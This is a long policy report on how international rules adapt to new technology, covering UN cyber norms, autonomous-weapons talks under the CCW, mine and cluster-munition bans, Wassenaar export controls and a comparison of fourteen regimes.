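- consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker
- help each other against criminals and terrorists
- respect human rights online
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer requests for help from a state under attack
- keep hardware and software supply chains safe
- encourage people to report security flaws

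The experts added that the norms do not restrict anything international law otherwise allows. They only "noted" a code of conduct that China, Russia and four Central Asian states had proposed.

### The critical infrastructure norm and Ukraine's power grid

Under the 2015 report's norm on critical infrastructure, a government should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that breaches its international obligations and intentionally damages such infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report. That afternoon, operators at a power company in western Ukraine watched attackers move their cursors and open circuit breakers.

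The attackers had entered the networks of three regional power companies months earlier, through emails with infected attachments, and had stolen staff passwords for remote login. They opened breakers at about thirty substations and cut off some 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre so that customers could not get through. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A year later, another attack cut the supply to part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time with software written to operate grid equipment directly.

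The norm already covered this attack. Like the chemical convention's ban, it applies whatever tool the attacker uses, and electricity is critical infrastructure on any reasonable definition. Ukraine blamed Russia almost at once, and Russia denied responsibility. American specialists travelled to Ukraine in early 2016 and published a description of the attack that helped utilities elsewhere defend themselves, which is roughly the kind of assistance the norms call for.

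Punishment took much longer. In July 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on a unit of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, citing the attacks on the Ukrainian grid among others. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers, none of whom has stood trial. One reason for the delay was evidence, as the 2015 experts had written that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough to hold that state responsible. Politics probably mattered too, since in 2015 few Western governments wanted a public quarrel with Moscow over a power cut of a few hours.

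The norm has a gap concerning preparation rather than new technology. An intruder who has not yet switched anything off has not clearly damaged or impaired the service, so a government can prepare to break the norm while claiming to respect it. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had hidden in the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently so they could disrupt those services in a crisis. China denied it. American newspapers have reported that the United States did something similar in Russia's grid.

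### The collapse of 2017

The fifth group's mandate included studying how international law applies to cyber operations, and the group split over this question. Western experts wanted the report to name three bodies of law. Self-defence lets a state respond with force to an armed attack. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as hacking back, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. International humanitarian law governs how armies fight during a war. Earlier groups had avoided naming these bodies of law. In 2015 the experts listed four principles of humanitarian law, including proportionality, without naming humanitarian law itself.

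Cuba's expert objected that applying humanitarian law to computer networks would legitimise war there, and that the draft treated malicious use of computers as equivalent to armed attack. Russia and China reportedly opposed the text too. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), written days after the talks ended, called the disputed points "legal soft-balls". Humanitarian law restrains both sides in a war, whoever started it, and accepting that it applies does not mean approving of the war. The article also suggested that the objectors may have wanted to deny Western governments a legal justification for responding to the objectors' own cyber operations.

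The American expert, Michele Markoff, similarly wrote in *Explanation of Position* (2017) that governments unwilling to affirm these rules must believe they are "free to act in or through cyberspace" without limits. The objectors had a better argument than this suggests. A state needs good intelligence to identify an attacker, so a right to hit back is worth far more to the United States than to Cuba. Just Security acknowledged the difference in capability but replied that it does not affect whether the right exists.

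The last session ended on 23 June 2017. The chairman, Karsten Geier of Germany, circulated a revised text in July, according to The Cipher Brief, but could not win agreement. On 27 June, four days after the session, a program called NotPetya spread from an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting package. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims had no way to get their files back. It crippled ministries and banks in Ukraine, then the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. A report that June would almost certainly not have stopped the attack, because the program was already written and the 2015 norms already covered much of what it did.

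### Two groups at once

In December 2018 the General Assembly set up two bodies to do nearly the same job. Russia had proposed an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join. The United States and its allies had proposed another expert group of 25 states. Many governments voted for both, and the obvious risk was that the two bodies would produce rival sets of rules.

The working group adopted a report by consensus in March 2021, and the expert group did so in May. Both kept the eleven norms, and the experts explained what each norm meant in practice. They also named international humanitarian law, noting that it applies only in armed conflict and that mentioning its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. Members had failed to agree on similar wording in 2017. Cuba was not in the 2021 expert group, but its objection had shaped the text.

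Relations between the United States and Russia were no better than in 2017. In December 2020 a security company discovered that intruders had hidden code in an update to network software made by the American firm SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the intruders used it to break into around a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. Washington blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions in April 2021. Six weeks later the American and Russian experts agreed on a report. It probably helped that the operation was espionage, which the norms do not forbid and both countries practise.

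A second working group of all UN members ran from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. It set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact during an incident, and in July 2025 it agreed on a permanent successor. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* explains that the new body's long name combines competing Russian and French proposals. The United States joined the consensus but rejected five paragraphs of the group's report and objected to its references to gender and the UN's development goals. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, welcomed the agreement but judged that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced the work on norms.

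### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The Global Mechanism, as diplomats call it, held its first session on 30 and 31 March 2026 and elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. It works in five-year cycles, with a full meeting each year and a review conference in the fifth. It also has two informal thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on helping poorer countries. Members spent most of the session on procedure, and Russia opened by objecting to how the chair had been nominated. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, the biggest dispute was over who would choose the leaders of the thematic groups. López planned to pick them after consultations, and the European Union, Egypt, Japan and others supported her. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba wanted members to approve them by consensus.

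López went ahead and appointed officials from Australia and Egypt to lead one group and officials from Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the other. At the meeting of 20 to 24 July, China complained that choosing subjects by the number of delegations in favour would turn consensus into a kind of vote, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Kiribati feared that procedural matters would take up the months before December. Russia renewed its call for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian information security association that attended.

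The meeting produced agendas for this year and next but did not add to the norms. India offered to pay for a website matching countries that need training with those that can provide it. López closed the meeting by asking for flexibility, saying that consensus "cannot in practice become an endless negotiation over every word", according to the United Nations transcript. López sent members a proposal for the thematic groups at the end of August and guiding questions in mid-November. The groups' first meetings were due from 7 to 11 December.

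Delegates discussed AI mainly as a threat. According to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), France, Japan, Brazil and others warned that AI speeds up attacks, makes fraudulent messages more convincing, and lets people with few resources do what once took experts. The EU's representative said attackers were using new AI models to exploit newly found software flaws almost at once. Members proposed no rule on AI, and some asked the Mechanism not to duplicate AI talks elsewhere in the UN. López also co-chairs one of those talks, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which may help the two forums share expertise.

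Outside experts may find it harder to help because a single state can keep any organisation out of the meetings without giving a reason, even though companies run most of the networks and discover most of the flaws. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) reports that 50 of 92 applicants were excluded in the first round. Western governments complained about the exclusions, though they use the power too. Estonia, with the EU's backing, kept out the Russian company Positive Technologies, which it accuses of supporting Russian intelligence.

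EU Cyber Direct also points to a drawback of making the body permanent. Delegates to the working groups often agreed only because their mandate was about to expire, and a permanent body has no such deadline. The review conference might provide some pressure, but it is four years away.

### Kulesza's three gaps

Joanna Kulesza, who teaches law at the University of Lodz in Poland, thinks international law has a timing problem. In *When law finally arrives, technology already moved on*, Kulesza (2026) divides the problem into three gaps and illustrates them mostly with crime. A classification gap opens when offenders move on before lawyers decide whether a new harm fits an old category. Courts spent more than a decade debating whether cryptocurrency counts as property under fraud law. England's High Court decided in 2019 that it does and Singapore's in 2022, but by then fraudsters had reorganised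 to make the money almost impossible to recover.

An implementation gap exists where the rule is clear but the procedures are too slow to enforce it. Police asking for help abroad may wait weeks, while a thief can move cryptocurrency across borders in minutes. An attribution gap, in Kulesza's sense, exists where cooperation fails because the offenders work from places where the government will not act or is itself involved. Attribution usually has a narrower meaning, which is identifying who did it.

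The UN Convention against Cybercrime is Kulesza's main test. Russia, which had refused to join the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, won a vote in 2019 to start negotiating a worldwide treaty, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Parties must outlaw the computer offenses it lists and help each other collect electronic evidence. The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs forty ratifications to enter into force, which Kulesza described in April 2026 as still far off.

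Kulesza looks for these gaps in "pig butchering", a scam in which a swindler spends weeks befriending a victim online and then recommends a fake investment. Compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos took an estimated $9.9 billion from such scams in 2024, often using trafficked people as forced labor. Each part of the scheme is a crime under the new treaty, so there is no classification gap. But the compounds send the money through unregulated channels, contact victims over encrypted services, and operate where foreign police have no power. Cambodia has signed the treaty but had not ratified it by April.

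AI can widen the implementation gap. European lawmakers debated for two decades whether computer-generated images of child abuse were realistic enough to fall under the law, and image models can now produce images that are. But the treaty's procedures rely on a company having records about the offender, and a person running a model on a home computer leaves no such records.

Kulesza calls it "indefensible" that the UN handles cybercrime in one committee and state conduct in another, and wants the Mechanism's thematic groups to connect the two. Kulesza also argues that a government that knowingly shelters the compounds breaches a legal duty to other states as well as failing to cooperate with their police. This argument would be useful if governments accepted it, but several, including Britain, regard the rule against knowingly sheltering such activity on a state's territory as a voluntary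 norm.

### Blame and sanctions

The norms have been more useful to governments that want to accuse another state in public. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya on the same day, and several allies joined them. In February 2022 hackers disabled thousands of Viasat satellite modems an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. The EU and its partners publicly blamed Russia in less than three months, compared with more than four years after the grid attack of 2015. In its declaration, the EU stressed that the Viasat attack broke expectations set by all UN members, including Russia.

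In July 2026 the EU imposed sanctions on Russian companies and individuals that it accuses of helping their country's intelligence services attack European networks. At the Mechanism's meeting a week later, the EU's representative justified the sanctions by citing the norms on critical infrastructure and on the use of a state's territory. Russia, replying to a similar speech by Italy, complained of "baseless accusations". Ukraine answered that public blame and sanctions were a joint protest against behaviour that endangers everyone.

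The EU's own legislation provides the legal authority for the sanctions, and governments could have blamed Russia without the UN norms. But Russian experts accepted the norms in 2015 and again in 2021, so Moscow cannot dismiss them as a Western invention. This makes it easier for allies to agree on a joint statement, and smaller countries can support one without taking sides on anything beyond the agreed text.

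There has been little visible effect on the states that get blamed. Russia kept attacking Ukrainian networks, and a travel ban matters little to an intelligence officer who never travels to Europe. The norms may have discouraged other governments from similar attacks, but nobody can measure how many they prevented.

### Speed or disagreement

The experts were held up by disagreement over decades-old rules, not by difficulty in understanding new technology. The dates make the process look too slow, since NotPetya struck four days after the 2017 talks failed, but the norms agreed in 2015 already applied to attacks that came years later. When Russia and the United States wanted a report, as in 2021, the experts produced one in about eighteen months of meetings.

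The big powers have disagreed since before most of the technology existed. Russia has wanted a binding treaty since the start. The United States long wanted states to apply existing law. Pawlak and Painter, in *Resetting cyber relations with the United States*, describe it as a principal architect of the UN framework. China has leaned towards Russia, and in March 2026 it was the only delegation to insist that developing the framework further matters as much as carrying it out.

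The three also share an interest in keeping their freedom to spy and prepare for war. None of them has pushed for a UN body that could investigate an attack and name the culprit, as inspectors have done for chemical weapons in Syria since 2018. Accusations therefore come from the victim and its allies, and the accused government can call them political. Many countries that cannot check the evidence prefer to stay neutral.

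Speed matters more for crime, where most governments want the same thing and slow paperwork gives criminals time to move the money. It may become more important for state operations too. If AI lets attackers use a flaw within hours of its discovery, the officials in the contact directory will have much less time to find out who is responsible before somebody retaliates.

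## Autonomous weapons and export controls: bodies where one state can block, 1996 to 2026

A single member can also block decisions in two other bodies that deal with fast-moving technology. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, 42 countries agree on which weapons and sensitive civilian goods need an export licence. Russia belongs to both, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other members have had to decide how long to wait for its agreement.

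### How the weapons convention works

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework, with almost all the rules about particular weapons in separate protocols. Each state chooses which protocols to join, with a minimum of two. The first three dealt with weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, with mines and booby traps, and with incendiary weapons. In 1995 the parties added a ban on lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet fielded. They adopted the fifth protocol, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, in 2003 and have added none since.

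Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a protocol, and the UN must convene a conference on it if a majority agrees, so the text does not give every state a veto over new talks. In practice, the parties have settled everything by consensus, including their agendas. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who writes that consensus has gradually shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". In his newsletter, Magnus Løvold openly favours a treaty on autonomous weapons, but he also gives the most detailed public account of the negotiations.

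### Thirteen years of mandates

The parties agreed in November 2013 to hold an informal meeting on lethal autonomous weapons. They met three times, from 2014 to 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Unlike the UN's cyber groups of the same name, this group is open to every party.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people stay responsible for their use because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The last principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject. The Russian Foreign Ministry has cited the principles to support a stronger claim, that the CCW is "the only optimal" place for the talks.

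The mandates changed slowly. The UN (2022) and the UN (2025) have printed the texts of 2021 and 2023.

| Year | What the parties agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions" that the technology raises |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

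Under the 2023 mandate the group met for ten days a year, thirty in all, and worked through successive versions of one draft. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiating from it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This definition covers drones, gun turrets and machines nobody has built yet, so it should stay applicable longer than the 1899 wording on gas shells.

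The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contained the definition, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. Human Rights Watch (2026) called it "significantly watered down". Brazil's delegate complained that it dropped the passages on reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version, and that its prohibitions were vaguer. Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental" and said that no delegation had got the text it wanted.

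### What the two sides want

A week later, the parties met to prepare for their five-yearly review conference, and many explained their positions, according to the machine-generated transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. Russia (2024) had argued more bluntly in a working paper that existing law applies in full and does not need to be adapted.

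The American delegate praised the September report but asked for more time. The group had not settled how existing law applies in detail, or when a government should repeat its legal review of a weapon after changing it. The second question is hard because armies review a weapon before they adopt it, and a later software update can change how it picks targets. The United States wanted a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges on national practice. In November it argued for voluntary norms over a treaty, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

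Supporters of a treaty answered that the group had already talked for a decade. Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Mexico and New Zealand wanted the conference to order negotiations on a text that would ban some systems and regulate the rest. Brazil said simply extending the old mandate was not acceptable. China took neither side and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

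Russia has a point that general rules last longer than specific ones. The law of war already forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. It applies to the commanders who plan and decide on attacks, but it does not settle how well they must understand a weapon's software, how large an area the weapon may search, or how long it may search before someone checks again, so armies with different answers could all claim to be obeying it.

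### The war in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the group was preparing for ten days of meetings under its vague 2021 mandate. Most small attack drones in the war's first two years needed a pilot to steer them by radio all the way to the target. Both armies learned to jam the radio link, and it often failed in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flew low. Engineers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and software on the drone tracks its image and steers the rest of the way without a signal. The parts are cheap, and developers say they raise the hit rate several times over.

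A drone like this falls outside the group's definition because a person selected the target. The next step is software that searches an area and chooses its own targets. It can run on much the same hardware, and companies in both countries have worked on it. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, cites August press reports of civilians killed by autonomous weapons in Ukraine. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, notes that Russia has been deploying semi-autonomous systems there while telling diplomats that no new rules are necessary.

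The war has made a future treaty harder to verify as well as to negotiate. An inspector who opens a captured drone may find a camera and a small computer that could support either human or autonomous targeting, and the side that launched it can say that a pilot chose the target. The group discussed traceability, meaning records that show who decided what, partly to address this problem, but the final report left traceability out.

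UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch conceded in March that they would miss that deadline.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the review conference, seven countries, including Austria and Panama, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft by the end of 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the discussion, proposed 30 days and a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained.

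Procedure was already breaking down. Since the invasion, the European Union, which is an observer, had used its speaking time to condemn Russia. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and without "politicised" remarks, and it wanted any state to be able to have an observer stopped. Because of this dispute, the 2024 annual meeting was informal (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). The next one lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. In the week before the review conference, two meetings on mines and unexploded munitions ended without adopting an agenda. The dispute over observers continued when the conference opened on 16 November 2026 (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

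Once the delegates reached the mandate, they worked mostly in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs how the text changed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate, with a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
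| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The group will work through 2027 and 2028. The parties will then decide whether the result becomes a binding protocol, and any of them can refuse.

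The verb probably matters less than the delegates' struggle over it suggests. The General Assembly also used "elaborate" in its mandates for the High Seas Treaty and the cybercrime convention, but both of those mandates specified a binding treaty. Losing the word "protocol" in Geneva was more serious, because supporters will have to win that argument again in 2028, after two more years of concessions to keep every state in the negotiations.

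The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It is progress, because the group can now draft an instrument, whereas previously it could only list elements of one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

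Governments have twice given up on the CCW and written a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 its parties tightened their protocol on mines but would not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban. Delegates finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and left without a deal. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which entered into force in March 1999.

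Cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, followed the same path. The CCW's 2006 review conference could not agree to negotiate on them, so Norway started its own process. Governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008, and it took effect in 2010. The ban's parties met this autumn in Laos, which American aircraft bombed heavily with these weapons in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026).

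The parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and similar explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to around 3,500 in 2013. They have since risen above 6,000 a year, largely because of wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. The parties to the cluster munition ban finished destroying their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million weapons, in 2023.

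The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither treaty. The mine ban still seems to have affected some of them. American forces largely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991, and successive presidents brought US policy close to the treaty's terms before reversing it. Russia has laid mines across much of southern and eastern Ukraine. In 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine cluster shells, which Russia was already using, and in 2024 it approved sending anti-personnel mines as well.

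In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban that December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and said they needed every available means of slowing an invasion. Ukraine, also a party to the mine ban, could not leave because a withdrawal does not take effect while the state is at war. It announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and other parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

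About 160 states remain in the mine ban. The departures are still serious, because these governments kept the rule for years while the threat seemed low and dropped it once the threat seemed high, as the great powers had done with the ban on bombing from balloons.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a committee called COCOM to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's sale. COCOM closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and dropped the veto over individual sales. Its members include Russia but not China. They agree on two lists, one of weapons and one of "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, and each government then licenses exports under its own law.

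Members update the lists once a year by consensus, and for a long time this worked fairly well, even though Russia had the same power to block then as it has now. In 2013 they added software for secretly breaking into computers, after reports that governments had used it against dissidents. Security researchers complained that the wording also covered the tools they used to find and fix flaws, and members corrected it by 2017.

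After the invasion of Ukraine, new entries on advanced chips and quantum computers stalled. The meetings are confidential, but officials from several members blame Russia. Members who wanted the controls put nearly identical texts into their own laws, without calling a conference or writing a treaty. Spain did so in 2023, and France, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were among those that followed in 2024. That September, the United States added controls on quantum computers and on equipment for making the most advanced chips, and exempted exports to countries that had adopted matching rules. The EU put the blocked items on its common list a year later.

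The quantum rules puzzled some physicists because several governments had published the same odd numbers without explaining them. The controls start at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but a machine that small needs a licence only if its error rate is extremely low. The error rate below which a machine needs a licence rises with the number of qubits, and above 2,000 qubits every machine needs one. Half a dozen countries are unlikely to have arrived at the same scale independently.

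These parallel controls are much quicker than a treaty, and they have some effect because few countries can make the goods. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Japanese and American firms make most of the other essential equipment. A Russian veto in Vienna cannot stop their governments from restricting sales.

The method has drawbacks. Governments that were not part of the private discussions can only copy or ignore the finished text. Exporters face start dates and licensing practices that differ by country, and a buyer may find a supplier in a member state that has not adopted the controls. The United States has the most influence over the content, and some allies suspect that its chip rules also serve its rivalry with China over AI. An advantage of the old lists was that officials from countries such as Turkey and India had helped to approve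 them.

### The case for consensus

Singapore's delegate made the best argument for staying in the CCW, which is that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective" without the states most able to build and use them. On this view, a treaty among only the willing states would bind the countries that least need its rules. South Korea and India also want the major military powers to take part.

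The great powers have sometimes joined agreements reached by consensus. The United States, Russia and China all accept the ban on blinding lasers. But the Pentagon had dropped its own plans for such weapons in the autumn of 1995, so the ban required little of it. Neither the United States nor Russia sees autonomous drones as weapons it can easily give up.

The argument also omits that a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a majority that adopted one over Russia's objection would not bind Russia. The veto protects a powerful state from a rule that others have agreed on and could cite against it. It also prevents willing governments from using the convention to bind themselves.

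Countries with something to give up also joined the mine ban, including Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, among the most heavily mined in the world, and Italy, once one of the largest exporters of mines. For these countries, the treaty was valuable even without the United States and Russia. In September, the Philippine delegate made a similar point, saying that autonomous weapons should not be mainly a matter for the great military powers.

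Treaties made only by willing states can also have drawbacks. In 2011 the CCW nearly adopted a protocol, supported by the United States and Russia, that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones. About fifty states, most of them already committed to the full ban, refused because they thought the protocol would make the remaining weapons seem acceptable. They may have been right, but it might have removed some of the oldest and least reliable bomblets from the arsenals that later supplied the war in Ukraine.

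A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would start in a weaker position than the mine ban did. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's count of 130 countries in favour of binding rules, but most of the leading producers oppose them. Ukraine and its neighbours are unlikely to give up a weapon that Russia keeps, having recently decided that they could not do without mines. Export controls worked outside Wassenaar because the governments willing to impose them were home to the companies that mattered, whereas most of the companies that matter for autonomous weapons are outside the countries that favour binding rules.

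Such a treaty could still bind the many armies that will buy these weapons rather than invent them, and would give their officers and suppliers a common standard. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had advised governments in August to prepare a procedural alternative in case consensus failed. Supporters could begin before the end of 2028. They could start from the December 2025 draft, which still had the passages on predictability and traceability, rather than from whatever text the group has produced by the end of 2028.

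## Why some regimes adapted and others did not

Governments have bypassed Russia's veto on chip controls but not, so far, on autonomous weapons, so a veto alone does not explain why some rules keep up with technology and others do not. The table compares fourteen attempts to update rules for a new technology or for new knowledge about an old one. In the first six rows, members agreed on a change within about ten years and mostly put it to use. In the other eight, they made the change much later, made it elsewhere or have not made it.

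| Case | Basis of the rule | Who can block a change | Time from problem to binding change | Staff and right to information | Did the strongest states want it? | Somewhere else to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship radio, 1902–12 | Conduct | Nobody, but states can stay out | About 10 years | Small office, no inspectors | Germany and US yes, Britain late | Marconi's own network |
| Ship transponders | Equipment | Over a third of parties, or half of tonnage | Under 3 years | Expert committee, checks in port | Yes | Hardly, since foreign ports apply the rules |
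| Ozone | Listed chemicals | Over a third of parties on limits; each state for itself on new chemicals | 4 years for CFCs, 10 for HFCs | Expert panels, national reports | Yes | Hardly, since the treaty restricts trade with outsiders |
| Radio frequencies | Bands and uses | No single state | 3 or 4 years between conferences | Engineers, government filings | Mostly | No, because of interference |
| Chemical weapons lists | Purpose, plus lists | Over a third of members voting | 27 months | About 500 staff, inspections | US yes, Russia reluctantly | Unlisted agents, in secret |
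| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material | Each state for itself | 6 years to a model text | Inspectors, limited access | Yes, for other countries | Hidden sites, or leaving |
| Missile warheads | Launchers, later warheads | Either side | 24 years | Satellites, later inspectors | Not until the 1980s | Not needed, since extra warheads were legal |
| Telephone charges | Payments between operators | Nobody, but states can stay out | 21 years, for some states | Secretariat, no inspectors | No | WTO, national regulators, internet |
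| Activities in orbit | General principles | Each state for itself | No amendment since 1967 | Small UN office | No | Deals between operators |
| Biological weapons checks | Purpose | Any member | None since 1992 | 4 staff, no inspections | US refused in 2001 | National controls |
| Cyber operations | Targets and effects | Any member | None since 1998 | No investigators | No | Joint accusations, sanctions |
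| Autonomous weapons | Function | Any party | None since 2013 | None | US and Russia no | A separate treaty |
| Sensitive exports | Lists of goods | Any member | Stalled since 2022 | Tiny secretariat | All but Russia | Matching national laws |
| Shipping emissions | Emissions per unit of energy | A third of parties, or half of tonnage | None before 2029 | Expert committee, checks in port | EU yes, US no | EU's own charges |

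Two columns match the outcome fairly well. In the first six rows, no single state could veto the change for everyone, and most of the strongest states wanted it. Both columns have exceptions. No government alone could block new rules on telephone charges or ships' emissions, yet those rules came late or have not been adopted. Nearly all the strong members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted the chip controls, but the arrangement failed to adopt them. The match with what strong states wanted also looks better than it is, because historians often infer a government's wishes from what it ended up doing.

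### A hard case for each explanation

The dispute over ships' emissions was the hardest test of fast amendment procedures. Opponents stopped the text before adoption, the one stage that tacit acceptance does not speed up. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that in December 2026 most countries still backed the core of the plan, including the fund, and "a handful" held it up. "A handful" probably understates the opposition, since 57 states had voted for the adjournment a year earlier. According to Gao, Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said he had not foreseen how drastically the international landscape would change. A fast procedure seems to save time on changes that few governments oppose, but it makes the adoption vote more important for contested changes, because opponents can no longer block the rule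 afterwards by doing nothing.

The broad wording of the biological weapons convention has lasted well, but the Soviet weapons programme showed that such wording achieves little without inspectors. Narrow wording does less harm where members can change it quickly. The ozone treaty's narrow list worked because the parties could tighten its limits quickly on expert advice. The 1899 gas declaration was also narrow, but its parties had no quick way to amend it.

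Governments can also agree on a rule that changes little, as they did with the 2015 cyber norms. The cyber talks succeeded in updating the text, but if adapting also means that the important actors follow it, the talks were a partial success at most.

Inspectors helped in the chemical and nuclear cases, but only while the host country let them in, as the IAEA found in Iran in 2025.

When governments can act outside the institution that was supposed to make a rule, they can save the rule but weaken the institution, as happened with the chip controls. Governments have stayed inside the ITU on radio because they had no such alternative.

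The mine ban is the best evidence that a rule can work without the support of the strongest states, but the departures of member states in 2025 and 2026 showed that it was weakest where the military stakes were highest.

### Which organisations survive

Fourteen cases are too few to separate five explanations, but some political scientists have studied larger samples. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. Members had replaced 61 with a successor, dissolved 58 and merged 40 into other bodies, while 48 had ended through inactivity. The 218 had lasted 23 years on average.

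Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used a proportional hazards model to estimate how much each trait raises or lowers an organisation's risk of ending in a given year, if it has survived until then. Each additional member state was associated with about 3% lower risk, and technical and scientific bodies had about 40% lower risk than economic ones. A large and varied membership may help because it brings a bigger budget, and because some members will still need the organisation when others lose interest. Regional organisations ended more often than global ones (41% compared with 28%). The model estimates a much wider gap, but it treats regional scope and restricted membership as separate traits when they nearly always occur together, so the plain percentages are safer to rely on.

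Eilstrup-Sangiovanni raises the objection that successful organisations attract members, so size may be a result of success. The First World War offers a partial check, because membership in 1914 could not have been a result of surviving the war. Of the 47 organisations that existed when the war began, 16 had ended by about a decade after the peace. The survivors had an average of 14 members in 1914, and the others had 7. Only 2 of the 19 technical bodies ended, compared with 9 of the 12 European regional ones.

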